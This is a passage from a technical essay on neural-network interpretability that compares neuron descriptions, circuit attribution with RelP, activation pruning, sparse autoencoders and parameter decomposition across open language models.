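Part of the change comes from the models. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and the 512-neuron transformer was very small even for its year. If Cammarata is right that neurons become more specific as a network gets more of them, the neurons in both would be less specific than those in a model with millions of neurons.

The describers improved as well. In 2023, GPT-4 read a set of passages and wrote a description. Goodfire's agents could form a guess, test it on new text and correct it. A result from another project gives some idea of how much this improvement may matter. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test in which the small model GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons. For each neuron, it then sorted 20 new passages into ten where the neuron fired and ten where it was silent. Accuracy was 87% for a network trained to keep few neurons active. This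 was 43% higher than for an ordinary network with the same loss, which must therefore have scored about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

So in 2026 a simple describer working on an ordinary network could still get a result much like those of 2023. The models in that study are not Qwen, and the test passages included weaker activations, so the gap between 61% and Goodfire's 95% has several possible causes. Researchers could separate them by running Goodfire's agents on GPT-2 XL and the 2023 procedure on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Good results from the agents on GPT-2 XL would mean that its neurons were readable all along and the field gave up on neurons because its tools were inadequate, while poor results would mean that neurons in the newer model are different.

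Counting poles separately helps only with gated neurons, and the models studied in 2023 had none. The one-layer transformer used ReLU, and GPT-2 uses a similar function that hardly goes below zero. Separate counting keeps modern neurons from looking worse than they are, but it can't explain why the older ones scored so low.

The other two changes come closer to changing the test to get a pass. Looking at outputs turns the "John" neuron from a failure into a success, even though we learn nothing new about when it fires. I think the change is fair, since a part's job includes what it does, and Bricken and colleagues had already asked for descriptions of both when a part fires and its effects. But they asked for the two descriptions to agree, and you can't tell from "adds John" which of the world's many Johns will make this neuron fire.

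Leaving out weak activations is more debatable. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top 3% or the bottom 3% of its range of values, and that stronger firings are easier to describe. If the model loses little without the rest, as their ablations suggest, it's reasonable to describe a neuron by its strong firings. But that description covers only those firings. As the toy network that computed absolute values showed, neurons in superposition can also appear to respond to one feature when they fire strongly and to a mix of features when they fire weakly.

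The evidence that a neuron's jobs can be described is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has only one. Changing the definition of a job can't make an invented text activate a neuron more strongly than its previous maximum, or make a simulation repair a model's predictions. Those results would have been surprising in 2023. The number of jobs a neuron has still depends partly on where one draws the lines between jobs, and a reader who disagrees with Goodfire's lines can get a different number from the same neurons.

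### Harder tests

The most useful next step would be to replace random text with near misses, which are passages that fit a neuron's description in a general way but do not activate it. For the *Titanic* neuron, these could be passages about other shipwrecks. Another easy check is to swap the descriptions of two neurons that respond to similar subjects. If the judge does about as well with the wrong description as with the right one, the descriptions capture the general topic but not what distinguishes one neuron from the other.

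In a mixture-of-experts model, the near misses should come from text that reaches the same expert. A neuron can only fire on tokens that the router sends it, so a judge might tell its activating text from random text just by recognising the kind of token the neuron's expert handles. inneratom-ai found signs of a related problem in two such models. The neurons' strongest activations fell on unusually few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. When the researchers grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the grouping. They haven't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not carry over.

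Random directions are the natural baseline, but comparing only the few strongest passages could make them look nearly as good as neurons. A random direction adds up the activations of every neuron in the layer with arbitrary weights. If one of those neurons occasionally fires fifty times as strongly as usual, the direction's top passages may simply be that neuron's top passages, and the direction will seem to have a clear meaning. The difference should show further down the list, where other neurons have more influence. If neurons are the real units, a random direction should have many more modes than a neuron, and its description should do much worse at simulation.

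Outsiders have the access needed for most of this, since the Qwen and Llama models are open. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will directly test Cammarata's 90% figure.

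## How many neurons does a model use at once?

Even a perfect description of every neuron would be of limited use if each prediction depended on most of them. Explaining a single word of output would mean reading hundreds of thousands of descriptions and working out how they combine. Researchers have used two methods to measure how many neurons matter at once. Some look for the neurons that settle one choice, such as the choice between "is" and "are". Others switch off as many neurons as they can and check how well the model still predicts ordinary text. The two methods give counts that differ by a factor of several hundred.

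### Choosing between "is" and "are"

Arora and colleagues used the first method on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. They gave the model sentence openings, such as "The parents", and paired each with one whose subject differed in number, such as "The parent". They wanted to explain how much higher the model scored the right verb form than the wrong one. They used four types of sentence, some with a second noun between the subject and the verb. For each type, they had 300 pairs for finding neurons and 40 for testing.

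Switching off the neurons one by one would take a separate run of the model for each neuron. Their method, called RelP, estimates all the effects together. It first records every neuron's activation at every token for both sentences of a pair. It then replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same result on that sentence. For example, SiLU(*z*) is *z* multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP freezes that factor at the value it had. It also freezes the attention weights and the number by which each normalization step divides the stream.

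In this simplified model, one backward pass from the score difference gives each neuron's gradient, which is how much the score difference would change per unit of activation. The neuron's attribution is

(activation on the sentence − activation on its pair) × gradient

If a neuron's activation is 2 after "The parents" and −1 after "The parent", and its gradient is 0.1, its attribution is 0.3.

Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two sums. For example, a gate sum of 3 and an up sum of 2 give an activation of about 5.7. Multiplying each sum by its gradient assigns 5.7 to the gate sum and 5.7 to the up sum, for a total of twice the activation. RelP halves both values so that they add up to the activation.

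The attributions are only estimates, so Arora and colleagues tested them on the original model. They kept the neurons with the highest attributions as they were and set all the others to their average activations. If *m* is the score difference, the test is

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with no neurons) / (*m* with all neurons − *m* with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit to its average and keeping everything else. That score, which they call completeness, should be 0, because any higher value means that neurons outside the circuit can do part of the job.

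About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. The same neuron at two tokens counts as two, so even a five-token sentence has more than two million candidates.

### Why earlier comparisons favoured learned features

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons became about a hundred times smaller when they used the activations in the middle of the MLP layer as the neurons. Earlier work had instead used the coordinates of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, where no set of axes is privileged, and had found that circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were much smaller than circuits made of these "neurons".

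Features still had a small advantage under the older attribution method, Integrated Gradients, but not under RelP. Integrated Gradients moves each activation in several steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages the gradients. The comparison somewhat favored the autoencoders, because their circuits could also include the error term, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, tested with Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were again about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from MLP outputs, and close in size to feature circuits.

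Small circuits can still be hard to interpret. The automated description of one of the highest-scoring neurons for these sentences mentioned the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can". When the researchers read the texts themselves, they found that the neuron's negative pole fires on plural subjects in English, and its positive pole fires, less cleanly, on what look like plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The description omitted this connection to plurals, which both poles share.

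In the city-to-capital task, researchers found 257 neurons with high attributions for a question about Dallas and picked out 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful. They sorted the 23 into six groups, and steering changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the idea of a state. In a set of 50 such questions, a single neuron whose description mentions state capitals could switch most answers from the capital to the state. Although one neuron can have this much effect, the six groups leave out about nine tenths of the neurons that the method found.

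### A circuit for a difference

Two hundred neurons are enough to determine whether the verb is singular or plural, but the model does much more than choose between the two. A neuron that raises the scores of "is" and "are" equally has no effect on the difference between them, so it is left out of the circuit, even if the model would have predicted a comma without it. The neurons outside the circuit also still contribute their average activations. Those averages come from sentences of the same kind, so they retain whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

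The circuit therefore explains the difference between two behaviors while the rest of the model's activity stays in place. This is often what researchers want. Someone investigating why a model refused a request cares about the difference between refusing and complying, and can ignore the neurons that make the answer grammatical. But researchers can't learn from the circuit how many neurons the model needs to produce a sentence.

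### Keeping the strongest 8%

Tigges and colleagues tested this more directly with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss on text rose by 2.9%. According to inneratom-ai, this kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. The selection changes from token to token, so a neuron set to zero on one token may be among the strongest on the next.

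The model also has a shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token regardless of the router, and the test left all of its neurons in place. Counting those neurons, inneratom-ai calculates that the test kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, rather than the 7.8% Goodfire reported. Those percentages imply that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons, so the test kept about 820 of 4,600 per layer. But when inneratom-ai ranked shared and routed neurons together, keeping 12%, or about 550 per layer, was enough for the same loss. Goodfire's figure was therefore moderately too low.

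Even 12% may be more than the model needs, because the strongest activations aren't always the most important. A neuron's contribution to the stream also depends on the length of its output vector, and its effect on the prediction depends on later layers. Choosing neurons by their estimated effect, as RelP does, might give a smaller set. Zeroing the weak activations can also push the layer's output outside the range that later layers normally receive. Replacing them with averages instead would show how much of the 2.9% comes from this.

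However, average loss can hide damage to particular abilities. The paper by Tigges and colleagues has a section on "restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", presumably the small positive ones that occur when a neuron's gate sum and up sum are both negative. If reasoning needed restoring, then pruning by strength had hurt it more than you would expect from a 2.9% rise in loss.

The test also doesn't show that the discarded activations are unused. It is like the faithfulness test without the completeness test. If removing only the strongest activations made the model perform badly, that would show that the weak ones can't substitute for them.

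### What a 2.9% rise in loss means

A language model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss is 2.0, a rise of 2.9% takes it to 2.058 and lowers the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. This change is small, but developers spend a lot of money on small improvements in loss, so we can also judge the rise by how much less computing power it would have taken to train a model with a loss of 2.058.

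Researchers estimate this with scaling laws. The best-known, the Chinchilla law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, gives the loss of a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If a developer divides the computing power *C* between weights and data in the best way, the loss above *E* is proportional to *C*^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β). The fraction of the original compute that would give the higher loss is then

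((2.0 − *E*) / (2.058 − *E*))^(1/γ)

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit has *E* = 1.693 and γ = 0.155. The fraction is 0.841 to the power of 6.46, or about a third.

The answer depends heavily on the fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a figure in the original work and found that the original optimizer had stopped too early. Their corrected fit has a higher floor. Another fit to the Chinchilla data, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), has an even higher floor.

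| Fit | *E* | γ | Compute for a loss of 2.058 instead of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.155 | 33% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.178 | 21% |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.905 | 0.199 | 9% |

These are illustrations, not measurements of the Qwen model. The starting loss of 2.0 is an assumption. Loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so a curve fitted to Chinchilla can't directly give a Qwen model's loss. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) used the same kind of conversion to argue that sparse autoencoders lose more than their usual scores suggest. Neel Nanda replied that finding the right scaling curve for a model is typically quite hard.

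A pruned model also differs from a less-trained one. Pruning might make every prediction slightly less certain but leave the model's knowledge intact, while a model trained with a third of the compute would never have learned some things. Converting the effect of pruning into training compute still gives a useful warning. If a description of the strong activations omits what the model learned from the last two thirds of its training compute, it may omit the abilities that distinguish a new model from its predecessor, which are often the ones people most want to understand.

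### A falling share and a rising number

Tigges and colleagues measured one model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense (with no router) and six were mixtures of experts. inneratom-ai allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The last column in this table adjusts for the different ranges of model sizes, assuming that the number rises steadily with each doubling in model size.

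| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

Gemma's rise looks far larger than Granite's mainly because the Gemma models cover a much wider range of sizes. Factors other than size also matter, since the Granite model with 2 billion weights needs more neurons per token than the OLMo model with 7 billion.

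Part of the increase comes from depth. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, but it also has 62 layers instead of 18. The number needed per layer rises sixfold, from about 780 to 4,600. In a comparison of two Granite mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai attributes most of the increase to the larger model's extra layers.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the falling share. The researchers tested Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on nine sets of questions. They kept the largest activations until these made up a chosen fraction of the layer's total, rather than keeping a fixed number of neurons. For example, if the activations were 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 and the fraction was three quarters, they would keep only the first two. They then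 looked for the highest share of activations they could remove while the model kept 99% of its accuracy. Larger models generally tolerated more removal, with some exceptions that the researchers attribute to uneven growth in width and depth, especially in the Qwen family.

Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the tolerable amount varied a lot between tasks. A single figure for how many neurons a model uses is therefore an average over the text the researchers chose, and a model may need many more neurons for an unfamiliar problem than for a web page.

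The evidence for the rising number comes only from inneratom-ai, a little-known group. Their post, their first on the forum LessWrong, appeared on 28 November 2026 and had no comments a day later. They asked Goodfire for criticism, but Goodfire doesn't appear to have replied. However, the reported counts match the Gemma shares and totals, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test because the models are public.

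### Is the budget fair to large models?

A 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to losing a larger share of training compute for some models than for others. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one has a loss of 2.0. On Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the rise is equivalent to training the small model with about two thirds of its compute, but the large one with only a third. The large model is closer to the lowest loss the fit allows, where each further improvement takes more compute.

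By this measure, the budget allows large models a greater loss than small ones. If large models could lose only as much equivalent compute as small ones, they would have to keep more neurons than inneratom-ai reports. The number of neurons used per token would then rise even faster with size, and the share would fall more slowly, or perhaps not at all. Repeating the test with a fixed loss of equivalent compute would be difficult, because each family needs its own scaling curve, but it would show whether large models really are sparser or only look sparser because the test allows them a greater loss.

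### What the router contributes

A mixture of experts reduces the number of neurons in use even before any pruning, because the model doesn't compute the neurons in experts that the router didn't choose. At about 550 neurons per layer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would need around 22,000 per token across its 40 layers. That is fewer than the smallest Qwen3 model needs, despite Qwen3.6-35B-A3B having nearly 60 times as many weights.

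Routing also seems to make individual neurons less polysemantic. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) used sparse probes, which try to detect a concept from the activations of only a few neurons, to compare expert neurons with those in dense models. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as the router activated a smaller share of the model.

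The reason may be that the router sorts tokens among the experts, which accounted for much of the neurons' selectivity in the two models that inneratom-ai checked. For example, if an expert receives only numbers, one of its neurons might fire only on those ending in 7, even though it would also fire on several unrelated words. In a dense model, the same neuron would receive those words too and look polysemantic.

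Someone explaining the model can mostly ignore how a neuron would respond to tokens it never receives. But the description "fires on numbers ending in 7" is then true only because the router controls which tokens reach the neuron, so a full explanation also has to cover how the router chooses.

### Readable parts in growing numbers

*LLMs are not already clean*, a post by inneratom-ai, measures how many neurons a model needs, whereas Cammarata's main claim is that each neuron is readable. Both can be right, because a prediction might need 286,000 neurons that each have one clear job. That would fit the view that the obstacle is scale.

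The rising number adds to Cammarata's account of growth. If a larger network only replaced each broad neuron with several narrower ones, its total would rise but the number needed for any one token would stay about the same. A sentence about a taxi would need one narrow car neuron instead of one broad one. Since the number per token rises, larger models must either use more information on each token or spread the same information over more neurons. The second possibility would fit the distributed view better. Researchers could test this by finding the neurons that a small and a large Gemma model each need for the same sentences, then checking whether the larger set covers more topics or repeats the same ones.

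In either case, nobody can read the result without help. At one description per second, a person would take 79 hours to read about the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token. There are even more connections than neurons. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the 1,000 neurons most important for choosing a verb form, they needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

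They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and have since built an automated system to group and describe them. Grouping is sensible, but a description of a group can be wrong even when the description of every neuron in it is right, so the groups will need their own tests.

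## Do learned features describe a network better than its neurons?

If neurons mix unrelated concepts, separating those concepts should give a better description of the network. Much of the field has worked on methods for doing this since 2023, and Shone and Dunlap note that few of today's interpretability tools use neurons. The results also test the superposition view, which holds that a network consists of a fixed set of features packed into fewer dimensions than there are features. If that is right, a good method should find roughly the same features every time, and together they should account for nearly everything the network does.

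### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes a vector *x* of activations from one place in the model and computes the activations of a long list of features. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

The encoder vector *e*ᵢ and the bias *b*ᵢ determine when feature *i* is active. The decoder vector *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction, and *c* is a fixed offset. There are usually many more features than numbers in *x*, so without some restriction the autoencoder could copy *x* perfectly and reveal nothing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, therefore minimized

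loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ|*d*ᵢ|

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature, and λ sets the balance between them.

The pentagon network, which has five features in two dimensions, shows how an autoencoder can recover features that nobody has labelled. Suppose all the feature directions have length 1, and *x* is the point the network produces when only feature 1 is active. An autoencoder that has learned the five directions can reconstruct *x* exactly from feature 1 alone, at a penalty of λ. It can also reconstruct *x* exactly from the two neighbouring features, but each would need a strength of 1.62, for a total penalty of 3.24λ. Training therefore favours using feature 1 alone.

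The penalty also makes features come out weaker than they should. For a single feature whose true strength is 1, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the feature comes out at 0.9. Many newer autoencoders, known as TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer transformer. The smallest had 512 features, the same as the number of neurons, and the largest had 131,072. They studied a set of 4,096 features most closely. A rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons gave the median feature 12 points out of 14 and the median neuron 0. Some features, such as one for Arabic script, had a clear function that no single neuron matched.

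This was good evidence that the layer contained readable structure that couldn't be seen by examining one neuron at a time. It did not establish that the features were the units the network itself used. A description in terms of 4,096 features can be more specific than one in terms of 512 neurons even if the network doesn't work in terms of either. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features were more than a convenient description.

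Anthropic was more confident when it announced the work, describing the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models as "engineering rather than science". Within eight months, Templeton and colleagues had trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, though they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they set this feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude wrote that it was the bridge.

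Anthropic was largely right about the engineering. The training loss fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power. But the largest dictionary was far from complete. About 65% of its features were "dead", meaning they were never active in 10 million tokens, which left fewer than 12 million in use. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that finding a feature for a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion live features, and thought that finding all the features would take more computing power than training the model.

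In 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked for a number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but didn't find a satisfactory one. Templeton and colleagues still had no accepted measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss as a stand-in. Without one, researchers can make dictionaries larger and train them with less compute, but can't easily tell whether they better describe what the network does.

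Like neurons, learned features can fire on inputs outside their main subject. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transport infrastructure, including trains, tunnels and wormholes, fires weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use in a mechanical part. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including interference, a flawed dictionary and the network's use of weak activations for loosely related ideas. They are not too concerned, because strong activations have the most effect on what the model does. Goodfire's researchers make the same argument about neurons, so anyone who accepts it for features should give it some weight for neurons too.

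Bricken and colleagues decomposed the neurons of a transformer's MLP layer, while Templeton and colleagues decomposed the residual stream, which has no neurons to compare the features with. Templeton and colleagues' success fits both the superposition view and Linsefors's position that the stream is crowded but the neurons aren't.

### What the reconstructions leave out

For all three dictionaries in Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers replace the original activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

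The usual score compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, which can make poor reconstructions look good. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 with the activations at zero and to 2.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 95% of the damage. But a model trained to a loss of 2.4 would need less than 1% of the original model's compute, according to the Chinchilla fit of Hoffmann and colleagues.

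*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites an OpenAI autoencoder with 16 million features. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues examined the part of the activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct. A simple linear function of the activations could predict about half of this error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. The part of the error that the researchers couldn't predict linearly seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the rest, which suggests that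 larger autoencoders won't remove it.

Some of the error may come from the sparse autoencoder itself. Recovering many sparse features exactly from a small number of activations is computationally very hard in general, and a one-layer encoder can only approximate the answer. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder because a stronger method might find features that the network itself can't access. The network may also contain structure that isn't made of sparse directions, such as the curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the length of a line. Researchers could estimate how much error comes from the autoencoder by training the same one on artificial activations generated from a known list of sparse features. Those activations would contain no other kind of structure, so any remaining error couldn't be due to it.

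### Features that split and features that don't come back

Bricken and colleagues found that features split as the dictionary grows. Their smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 features had three: one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that features from larger dictionaries often aren't more basic than those from smaller ones. When they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some only replaced an existing feature, but others improved the reconstruction,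 which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

The sparsity penalty alone can explain the Einstein feature, even if the network has no separate Einstein direction. Suppose the network represents Einstein only by activating three perpendicular directions of length 1, each at strength 1. An autoencoder that uses three features incurs a penalty of 3λ. One that uses a single feature for the combination activates it at strength √3, for a penalty of about 1.73λ. Training will therefore tend to add the combined feature if the dictionary has enough room. TopK autoencoders also favor combined features, because each takes up one of the allowed active features instead of three. Finding a feature in a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network treats it as a unit.

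The dictionaries also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The autoencoders shared about 30% of their features. If the network had one true list of features and the method found it, they should have shared many more.

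In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the view that models have basic features, and propose that a dictionary finds the most common ones first. If so, a larger dictionary should keep the features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that occur often in both texts, and a big enough dictionary should contain both a general feature and more specific versions of it. All three predictions held in tests of dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector.

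If that is right, splitting is less worrying. A dictionary loses something when it replaces "dog" with twenty breeds, but adding "poodle" alongside "dog" only adds detail. The theory is also consistent with the 30% figure if the shared features are mainly the common ones, which would be easy to check. But some of the stability might come from the text. Any method that looks for frequent patterns in English will repeatedly find French quotations and legal boilerplate, whether or not a particular network uses them.

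### Features in a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about language, so learning can't explain a good score for their features.

The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, either keeping the original token vectors or replacing those too. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token repeated.

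For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The control scored close to chance. But in the larger Pythia models, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of the trained networks. Several measures of reconstruction quality were also similar.

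Each token enters the network as its own vector, and a random network scrambles these vectors but keeps them distinct. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that fires on the word "bank", and such a feature is easy to explain correctly.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained network, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the autoencoder's features did capture something specific to the trained network that the standard scores didn't measure.

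The work first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The January 2026 revision attributes the problem to the metrics, which fits the results better. Defenders of sparse autoencoders can also point to cases where the scores do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in small models, Bricken and colleagues had found one in their one-layer transformer, and other researchers found that autoencoders recovered far more from a trained chess-playing model than from a random one.

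Still, the result weakens the argument, which many people had found persuasive, that features must be real because we can describe them so well. Neurons need the same check. The simulation test that Tigges and colleagues ran on neurons is safer than their test with random text because a random network has no useful predictions to restore.

### Splitting the weights instead

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only what is present at one point in the network. Transcoders, unlike autoencoders, learn to imitate an MLP layer, using sparse features to predict its output from its input. But a transcoder has a different structure from the layer, so researchers can't easily translate a change to the transcoder into a change to the model's weights, or be sure that the transcoder will stay accurate on unfamiliar text. Cammarata objects that the whole approach leads researchers to study a second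 model and usually ignore the original.

Parameter decomposition avoids some of these problems by dividing the network's own weights into components that add up to the original. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It looks for components that are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. APD recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but each component was as large as the whole network, and Goodfire says the method takes too much computation and is too sensitive to its settings to scale up.

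*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the parts much smaller. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. If a subcomponent reads (3, 0) and writes (1, 2), the input (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with (3, 0), so the subcomponent outputs 3 times (1, 2), or (3, 6). For a matrix that connects 768 numbers to 3,072, a subcomponent needs only 3,840 numbers, while a full component needs 2.4 million. The method also no longer estimates importance from gradients, which often poorly predict the effect of removing a part. Instead, a small network learns to predict which subcomponents the model does not need on each token, and random ablations test its predictions.

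The third version, which Goodfire published in May 2026, is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). In addition to random ablations, it searches for the combination of "unimportant" subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand it. The combination matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one raises the score of "is" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the unimportant subcomponents together could miss the effects of both. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so VPD has to treat both as important.

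Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights. The decomposition left 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which about 205 (2%) were important on an average token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training |
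|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each one scaled by its estimated importance | 2.99 | 9% |

In a perfect decomposition, the unimportant subcomponents would make no difference, so the last two rows would match the second. In this one, those subcomponents evidently do make a difference. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey say that VPD compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, since they decomposed a whole model and OpenAI replaced only one layer. But GPT-4 is so much larger and better trained that the two percentages are hard to compare.

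VPD is less prone to splitting than transcoders are. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, VPD used about the same number each time, while transcoders used more features when more were available. VPD's training discourages splitting because subcomponents marked as unimportant can be switched back on at any moment. If VPD split one mechanism into ten narrow copies and marked only one as important, switching the other nine back on would spoil the output. The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders. VPD also works on attention layers, which have no neurons, and most of the subcomponents it found there spread across several heads.

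Goodfire argues that subcomponents are real computational structure if they are simple and rarely needed, add up to the original network, and still behave like it. VPD meets the last condition only in part. An adversary given 20 steps to find a damaging combination of subcomponents changed the model's predictions noticeably, and one given 160 steps destroyed them. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey point out that complete robustness might be too much to ask, since an adversary can assemble combinations that no real input would produce.

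Explanations must also be much longer to pass the stricter test. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">". An explanation with 14 subcomponents reproduces this prediction when everything else is off, but it fails completely against an adversary. For the shorter text "< u", an explanation needs 162 subcomponents to withstand an adversary. Circuits that researchers check only by switching everything else off, or setting it to an average, may leave out a lot.

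In the most direct test of understanding, the researchers picked a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons and successfully changed its output to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. Fine-tuning on 10 examples had fewer side effects on the surrounding text than this manual edit but more elsewhere, and fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer in both places. The researchers admit that they chose an easy case, but an autoencoder feature would not have corresponded to a piece of the model that they could rewrite.

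### Fewer subcomponents than neurons

The model in this study has four MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 12,288 altogether. The researchers allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents, but it used fewer than 10,000, including those in the attention layers. This is one reason Linsefors doubts that MLP neurons are in superposition. The difference between the two counts is largest in the model's second layer, where 386 of the 848 subcomponents belong to attention, leaving about 460 for 3,072 neurons.

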